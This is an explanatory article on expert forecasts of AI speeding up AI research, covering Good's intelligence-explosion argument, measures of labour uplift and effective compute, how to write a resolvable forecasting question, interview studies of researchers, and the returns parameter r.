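# Expert forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

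## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. Since about 2025, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given a growing share of the work to their own AI systems, which write code, run experiments and help decide what to try next. Many researchers expect that share to keep growing and AI to improve faster as a result. They disagree about how much faster, how soon, and whether the process would then become self-sustaining.

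### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the technology, and its best-known form comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German ciphers alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), found the same argument in a 1959 paper by Good, and similar arguments in John von Neumann's 1949 lectures and a 1951 talk by Turing.

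Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. No one did, which counts against his forecast but does not refute it, since he gave only somewhat better than even odds.

The word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem than the date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point to it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A machine that can design a better machine need not set off an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, that successor designs one 25% better than itself, the next gain is 12.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none becomes two and a half times as good as the first. The loop can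 also stall if it lacks something that better design cannot provide, so it matters what inputs AI progress needs.

### What goes into AI progress

Progress in AI depends on computing power (usually called "compute"), data, research labour and experiments. AI can supply some of these much more easily than others.

Compute means chips and the data centres that house them. Companies use it to train new models, run experiments and run finished models. AI already helps engineers design chips, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI can quickly find ways to get more out of the chips a company already has. For this reason, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat software as a separate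 route to very fast progress. Software here includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools around the model, all of which can be improved without building a new factory.

AI can compensate for a shortage of training data more easily in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now make up part of the shortfall by generating their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check grades the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that worked. In biology, answers often can't be checked automatically because they have to come from a laboratory.

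AI contributes most directly to AI research by supplying labour. To estimate how much it could supply, Chan and colleagues start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that OpenAI could generate in a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would amount to about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes systems that do not exist yet, which match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that none of the compute serves paying customers.

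Experiments need both labour and compute. AI agents can design and launch many more experiments than people can, but all of them share the same stock of chips. Some experiments are also slow no matter who launches them, such as large training runs, which can take three months or more.

In one turn of the loop, a company trains a model and uses it for the company's own research. Copies of the model write code, run experiments and analyze the results, and they find a training method that reaches the same performance with half the compute. The company uses this method in its next training run, so with the same chips it can train a model that would previously have required twice as many. The new model is better at research than the old one, and the company uses it to start the next turn.

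Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small test of the middle of this circuit. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic also set the goal in advance, and it still found Claude well behind people at choosing goals.

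### Three claims

Someone can believe that AI helps researchers without believing that it speeds up AI progress, and can believe that it speeds up AI progress without believing that each gain will speed up the next until the result is an intelligence explosion. Public argument tends to treat these three claims as one.

The claim that AI helps researchers is the easiest to support. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, notes that merging eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic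 assumptions, Kwa still estimates that a researcher's total output more than doubles, though some colleagues at METR dispute this.

Even a large gain for researchers can turn into a modest gain in the pace of progress. If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 22 hours, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. The pace of progress rises by even less unless compute and data grow too. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) applies the same reasoning in reverse to argue that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up research work by far more than a factor of two. Linch is arguing for political action against the AI companies, but the inference holds if AI's help with research alone caused the doubling.

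That condition needs checking, because progress can speed up for other reasons. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether people or AI did the work behind it. Showing that AI raised the pace requires ruling out such other explanations, as METR tried to do when it estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

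The claim that the rise feeds itself is separate, because AI might double the pace of progress once and raise it no further. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case in which AI keeps progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough for that, though it seems to be getting stronger. Even full automation of research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, for the same reason that Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified.

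From here on, "intelligence explosion" means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that capabilities grow far beyond the earlier trend. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them can change a forecast a good deal. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a mathematical idealisation that no physical process could satisfy. A researcher with the same views about AI could therefore give an explosion a 50% chance under Chan and colleagues' definition and no chance under Cunningham and colleagues'.

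Anthropic describes three futures that match the three claims fairly well. In the first, the trend stalls, and the world adopts AI tools that remain about as good as those of 2026. In the second, gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors. Anthropic expects the second and considers a stall unlikely. It has a stake in the question, and it also has more data on it than almost anyone else.

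### Where forecasts come from

Researchers collect expectations about AI speeding up AI research in several ways, each with its own limitations. One way is to interview a few people at length. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Interviews bring out the reasons behind a view but are a poor guide to how common it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may well care more about the subject than those who didn't.

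A mass survey sends one fixed questionnaire to hundreds or thousands of researchers. It gives a better picture of a whole field, but the answers are brief and respondents may interpret the questions differently. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so changes in the answers reflect changes of mind rather than different respondents. Panels often mix AI specialists with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some expert panels answer only once, as in the pilot study behind METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

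A forecasting platform is a website where anyone can enter a probability and revise it as news arrives. The platform scores the forecasts when the question resolves, meaning that someone decides the answer under rules written in advance. In a prediction market, traders stake money instead of receiving a score. They buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%.

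A model-based forecast derives its dates from a measured trend or a set of equations. In a simple example, Chan and colleagues extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. They report that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the doubling continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will handle tasks that take a human expert several months. This forecast also depends on judgement, because the forecasters had to choose the trend and decide that it would last.

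### How to read a date

A forecast of when something will happen is usually a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the possible years, often reserving some for "never". Adding up the probabilities from the present through a given year gives the chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The 10th percentile is the year in which this total reaches 10%, and the median is the year in which it reaches 50%.

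Suppose that Ana and Ben both give 2032 as their median for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. Ana's 10th percentile is 2030 and her 90th is 2036. Ben's 10th percentile is 2027, and he has no 90th percentile because he thinks there is a 20% chance that it never happens. Their shared median hides a difference that matters to anyone who has to prepare for 2027, because Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of such an AI by then and Ana thinks the chance is much lower. Forecasters seldom report an average date because a forecast that includes some chance of "never", like Ben's, doesn't have one.

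A forecaster's median is the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, and it need not be the year the forecaster considers most likely. In surveys, "median" can also refer to the middle response when all the answers are put in order. A survey median of 2032 may come from respondents who broadly agree on the early 2030s, or from respondents split between 2028 and 2060, with hardly anyone in between.

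### Why anyone asks for forecasts

Expert opinion is needed partly because the direct evidence of how far AI speeds up AI research is recent and incomplete. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it helps the people building the next one, so companies rely on counts of code and staff surveys. METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's February risk report that May, found that a staff survey in the report offered little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

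Most of the evidence that would settle the question is also held by the companies, which use their newest systems internally first and set the terms on which outsiders see that evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), saying it could help competitors. Such access can change the conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already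 crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Governments have another reason to seek forecasts. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would move too fast for ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare beforehand, based on forecasts. Waiting may not improve the public evidence much, because 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for AI research to themselves.

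## Defining a speed-up precisely enough to forecast

In November 2026, estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic ranged from 1.7x to about 12x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated 1.7x in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's central estimate was 1.9x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Cotra (2026) suggested about 10x in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and mentioned that some Anthropic staff had informally reported 12x.

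All of these figures could be right, because they measure different things. METR's 1.9x is how much faster Anthropic's models improved, whatever the cause. Lifland and colleagues' 1.7x is the part of that speed-up they attribute to AI. The 10x and 12x describe how much faster the researchers work. A forecaster asked whether AI will "triple the speed of AI research" by 2028 could reasonably give very different answers depending on which of these the question refers to.

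### Labour uplift

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human researchers, with computing power held fixed. This factor depends on what counts as output. Suppose a researcher would normally spend an eight-hour day on one analysis. With AI the analysis takes six hours, and the researcher uses the remaining two to have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 14 hours by hand. The uplift is 8/6, or about 1.3x, for the analysis alone. It rises to 2.75x when both tasks are counted, because 22 hours' worth of work was done in eight. If the dashboard is only as valuable to the project as four hours of ordinary work, the value of the day's output is 1.5 times what it would have been without AI.

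METR (2026) argues that uplift in value should generally fall between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones. Researchers can stick to their old tasks, so value should rise at least as much as those tasks speed up. But they also shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker, including work that wasn't worth doing without it, and this inflates the figure for new tasks.

Value matters most for AI progress and is the hardest of the three to judge. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. The medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated AI's help. METR recommends that companies put such questions to managers or productivity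 researchers rather than to the people doing the work.

Nobody can observe labour uplift directly, since nobody sees the same month's work done without AI. A company can count lines of code, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa cites an early-2025 trial in which developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Experiments avoid some of these problems. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make the same piece of training code run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants couldn't switch to easier work. But the design compares two AI models on one kind of task, so it can't measure the total uplift over working without AI.

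"Tenfold uplift" could also mean either ten times as many researchers or the same researchers working ten times as fast. Cotra means the latter, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up by the same factor, because some steps have to follow others. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of additional engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, since someone has to identify, build and test each improvement first.

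### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with a stated past period. A labour uplift of u normally raises this pace by less than u, and the size of the gap depends on the inputs that AI does not speed up.

Suppose half of the time between one advance and the next is spent on work that AI can speed up, and the other half on things it can't, such as waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the first half u times faster, the pace of advances rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/u). Alternatively, suppose the pace grows as the square root of labour, so that doubling the pace takes four times the labour.

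| Labour uplift (u) | Pace if half the work cannot be sped up | Pace if it grows as the square root of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.26x | 1.30x |
| 3x | 1.50x | 1.73x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x |

Both rules are illustrations, and they differ in their assumptions about bottlenecks. Under the first, extra labour never speeds up the slow half of the work, so the pace can never reach 2x. The square-root rule has no ceiling, on the assumption that plentiful labour can always partly make up for scarce compute, for instance by working out which experiments are worth running. At an uplift of 1.7x the two rules give nearly the same pace, so early data would hardly help anyone choose between them, but at 10x the results are far apart. A pace of 1.7x requires an uplift of about 5.7x if half the work is stuck, and about 2.9x under the square-root rule.

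There is some evidence against strict bottlenecks, at least within a researcher's own job. Kwa models that job as half coding and half everything else, with a parameter for how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Setting the parameter to zero gives the first rule, and setting it to one gives the square root. At zero, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because researchers would have no reason to write more code than the rest of the job could use. Anthropic's code output per person rose eightfold, so zero looks wrong if the extra code is comparable to the old and researchers spend their time sensibly. This evidence doesn't show how far labour can replace compute, which matters more for the pace of progress.

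Cotra converts in the other direction, from a doubled pace to the uplift behind it. She measures pace by the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. They would have to improve three times as fast if algorithms and hardware each supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms supplied two thirds. Cotra settles on 2x to 3x, to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused. Under the square-root rule, this range is squared to give a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

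That is the uplift needed to start progress at the doubled pace. The uplift must keep rising to maintain that pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate. Cotra's figure of about 10x allows for several months of this rise.

Others get quite different numbers for the same doubling. Kwa gets about 3.5x by applying a single exponent of 0.55 to labour, without Cotra's separate step for algorithms. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5x and puts the requirement in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8x. The same post interprets Anthropic's public statements as implying something like 40x, though that figure rests on a staff survey that may not correspond to any particular notion of uplift. Because these numbers differ so much, readers can infer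 little about the pace of progress from a forecast of labour uplift unless the forecaster also states the conversion.

### Benchmark scores

In practice, most questions about the pace of progress rely on test scores. Anyone can test a released model, but only the company and its invited guests can test the others. This affects the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration stood at about 1.7x, and that adding recent internal models took it to about 1.9x. (The earlier figure has nothing to do with the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.)

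The 1.9x is a growth rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4x when models from all developers were included. So a question about whether Anthropic's progress will "double on the index" could resolve either way on the same data unless it specifies the method of analysis.

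Single benchmarks are simpler, but they stop measuring progress reliably once models can solve their hardest tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test suite, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on its abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might therefore have been a statistical artifact.

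A benchmark can also be a poor stand-in for research. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test it used as an indicator of AI's ability to improve AI. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The test's makers also change the problems over time. The forecast was clearly too low, but five programming problems are weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

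*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists more general weaknesses of benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, scores depend on the tools around the model, and benchmarks leave out the vague goals and messy feedback of real research. The paper concludes that scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is.

### Tasks automated, and milestones

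A question can instead be about the share of research tasks that AI carries out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two forecasting models that split AI R&D into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. Only the companies can observe the real share. Anthropic has published a graph of its R&D tasks by level of automation, which Lifland and colleagues use for one of their extrapolations.

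The share depends on which tasks are counted, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that this can change. Researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI does it, while new tasks appear, such as reading through AI logs. Even an accurate share is hard to turn into a speed. If the remaining work is a strict bottleneck, automating half of the work can at most double the pace, automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold, so nearly all of the acceleration comes when automation is almost complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that growing automation is needed just to keep progress at its current pace, in which case automation could increase without any acceleration.

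Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest indirect signs of automation, including the share of R&D spending that goes to compute and which actions AI may take without human approval. Staff numbers are less reliable than they seem, because people become more valuable while they are the last bottleneck. A company close to full automation might therefore still be hiring.

Some forecasts use a milestone, a single event, instead of a sliding scale. Lifland and colleagues forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition is clear enough to reason about, but no company will ever face that choice, so no public event will mark the date. A company could pass the milestone and keep all its researchers because people and AI together still did better than AI alone. Eth and Davidson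 use a different milestone, AI that can handle the entire development cycle by itself. Such a system might work without people and still do worse than the best human team, so the two milestones could be reached years apart.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold, according to Cotra. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic can meet the threshold before anyone has measured one, so forecasting a measured doubling is a different question. Cotra also reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already.

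### A threefold acceleration in effective compute

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute made one of the more careful attempts to define a speed-up, for a small pilot study. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

"Relative" means that the increases multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration would fit that millionfold increase into two years, which takes growth of 1,000x a year. Each tenfold increase would then take four months instead of a year. Someone who took "threefold acceleration" to mean three times the yearly factor would expect only 30x a year, and would be forecasting something far easier to achieve.

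This is a high bar for AI R&D. If hardware and algorithms had each supplied half of the earlier growth (about 3.2x a year each) and hardware continued at its old rate, algorithms would have to supply about 316x a year. That is five times their old speed on a log scale, and under the square-root rule it would take a 25x labour uplift.

Under this wording, growth doesn't have to be even, so a tenfold year followed by a 100,000-fold year would count. AI doesn't have to be the cause either, so an enormous jump in spending on chips would also count. METR's informal explanation differs slightly from the formal question. It describes three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. That makes the baseline roughly 2022 to 2025, so the informal version is harder to satisfy if progress was faster then than between 2018 and 2024. METR saw signs in the written answers that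 some participants had understood the concepts differently.

Measuring the quantity is harder still. The increase between two models is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt them. For models several years apart, nobody will ever run that experiment, because it could take more computing power than exists. Small experiments are an uncertain guide, since an algorithm's advantage can depend on scale. In a comparison cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

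It is also hard to decide whether two models perform equally well. Researchers have often used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't capture what later training adds, including the ability to reason through a problem. Benchmarks don't help much when the models differ greatly in ability, because the weaker model gets almost nothing right on a test hard enough for the stronger one, and the stronger one gets full marks on an easier test. Two models may also have different strengths, with one writing better code and the other better prose.

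METR and the institute settled this by imagining a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. This at least tells participants what "performance" means. But the panel is hypothetical, so no one will announce its verdict, and forecasters have to predict what such experts would have concluded. This works for comparing the views of people who answer at the same time, but someone would have to convene a real panel or agree on a substitute to score the forecasts in 2029.

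AI Impacts, a research project that surveys large numbers of AI researchers, asks about something much broader. Its respondents judge an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress in general more than ten times faster within five years. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of "technological progress" or to tell when the five years begin. A researcher could expect METR's threefold acceleration and still reject this argument, because drug trials and power stations may take years however good AI becomes. Another could accept the argument but give a very low probability in answer to METR's question, because they think AI won't do nearly all research until the 2040s. The two sets of answers therefore shouldn't be averaged or treated as a disagreement between respondents.

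### A checklist for a usable question

The following points apply to any question about AI speeding up AI research. The running example is whether one company's models will improve three times as fast as they used to.

1. Name one quantity and say how to calculate it. In the example, this could be points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index over twelve months, counting the company's best model at each date. If the speed-up has to come from AI, say so, and say how anyone will separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

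2. Give the baseline as dates. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025, and the 2025 pilot uses 2018 to 2024, so "3x" means different things in each. It also helps to fix the baseline's numerical value when the question opens, so that later corrections don't move the bar.

3. Set a deadline, and state whether the measured period has to end by then or only begin. A twelve-month rate that must be complete by the end of 2027 has to start by the end of 2026.

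4. Choose the data source, including its version. State whether unreleased models count, and name a replacement in case the test becomes too easy or its makers change the problems.

5. Say who decides. A company knows the most about its own progress, but it also has the most at stake, and an outside evaluator may disagree with it, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the decision rests on a panel's judgement, the panel has to exist.

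6. Decide in advance what happens if the data stay secret. Resolving the question as "no" turns it partly into a forecast of whether the company will publish. Cancelling it may throw out the very cases in which progress was fastest. A third option is to accept the published conclusion of an evaluator who has seen the data, as readers of METR's redacted assessment have to do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Published totals could resolve a question about the industry, though not one about a single company.

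## What AI researchers expect and the reasons they give

Few researchers state their expectations precisely enough to answer a forecasting question, but in an hour-long conversation they can explain what holds AI research back and whether AI could overcome it. Three teams recorded such explanations in 2024 and 2025.

### The bottlenecks researchers saw in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. All eight expected automation to come mainly in engineering, which is mostly coding and debugging. Planning research mattered just as much to them but took far less of their time. They disagreed widely about the pace. Two expected agents that could implement and run an experiment from a plain-language description, which might automate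 half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help from better coding assistants, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

The participants thought AI fell short in reliability, open-ended planning, deep reasoning, novelty and the use of long documents or code bases. One of them said reliability matters so much because, if an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

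Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to implement well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs on its own. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The two optimists came closest to being right about engineering. AI's ability to produce novel work is harder to check, and researchers still argue about it.

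For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked the interviewees to assume that AI could do AI research and say what would happen. Each imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times the labour, while its compute for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

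Most of the five researchers named compute as the main bottleneck, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Their forecasts still ranged from a 1.5x speedup (three years of progress in two) to a 20x speedup (60 years of progress in three). Much of the gap came from their different estimates of how much more AI could learn from the same chips. One expected better-designed experiments to speed up experimental work by 15%, while another expected them to speed it up by a factor of two to five.

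Under the two conversion rules from the previous section, 900 times the labour raises the pace to just under 2x if half the work cannot be sped up, and to 30x if the pace grows as the square root of labour. Nearly all the answers fall between these figures, so researchers can agree that compute is the bottleneck and still differ widely on how much it limits the pace. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks, and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even so, none of the five expected the pace to rise anywhere near as much as the labour.

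### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed more people, with a wider range of opinions. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from nonprofits and other firms.

The team found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team also asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them. This method still favours people who already work on the subject, so the study's counts describe only these 25 people.

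The counts also depend on how the team read the transcripts. Field alone sorted recurring ideas into themes, and no second reader checked the result. The team gave transcripts one at a time to Claude, which is made by one of the companies whose staff they had interviewed, to place participants in opposing camps for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. In the paper's chart, which covers the 20 who gave a clear answer, only half are in that camp. A difference of a few people between two groups could easily come from how the transcripts were coded.

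Seventeen participants described roughly the same three-stage path. AI begins as a tool that makes researchers faster while people check its work. It then becomes a collaborator that handles whole parts of a project while people set the direction. In the last stage, it runs complete research cycles by itself. A professor expected companies to push people out at this point, because "the human will become the bottleneck".

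Twenty of the 25 people named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it could make every other risk arrive faster than society can respond. A follow-up article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), reports that 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that the gains would compound. At least 11 people must therefore have held both views, which are compatible because someone can consider automated AI research dangerous while giving an intelligence explosion a modest probability.

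### Whether AI can supply the ideas

Of the 21 interviewees who gave Field a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. One professor described much of AI research as a huge search through design choices, such as the settings of a training run, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A company researcher was watching for a model that can reliably rank its own answers, and thought human time would no longer limit progress after that.

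The doubters mostly thought AI could carry out research but might not come up with the ideas. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience can't tell in advance which are which. That leaves little to train a model on, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two other participants said AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to discard the bad ones. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can already predict better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work. This weakens the worry about discarding bad ideas more than the worry about coming up with good ones, since judging a proposed idea is easier than inventing a new approach.

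The same PhD student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two. So the two sides may agree that AI will make useful discoveries but disagree about whether many ordinary ones are enough. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that AI agents can speed up progress on narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as making models more efficient, but is sceptical that this will lead to explosive progress.

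Efficiency gains are a bigger concession than they appear, because if AI systems do the research, reducing the compute each one needs lets the same chips run more of them.

### The returns parameter r

Eth and Davidson use a number, r, to work out whether that loop would speed up or fade. It is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software doubles when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking, whether by running more AI researchers or better ones. A low r means that improvements quickly become harder to find.

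The simplest example starts with a fixed stock of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. After another doubling, they can run four. The table shows how long each doubling takes under three assumptions about how much harder the work becomes.

| Doubling | Papers needed triple each time (r ≈ 0.63) | Papers needed double each time (r = 1) | Papers needed rise by half each time (r ≈ 1.7) |
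|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 3 months | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 2 months | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 6.8 months | 2 months | 0.8 months |
| Fifth | 10.1 months | 2 months | 0.6 months |

The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling less than doubles. If the work triples, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long, which would mean infinitely many doublings within eight months. That cannot happen, because software would reach the limits of what a fixed set of chips can do, and r would fall towards zero on the way. Nobody knows how far those limits are beyond the abilities of the first automated researchers.

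Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. An r below 1 still allows fast progress for a while. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to how much the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from more and better chips.

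To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly algorithms had improved with how quickly the research effort behind them had grown. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that such studies miss, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains had come while compute was growing. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 71% as long, so their range includes both a quick fade and an explosion.

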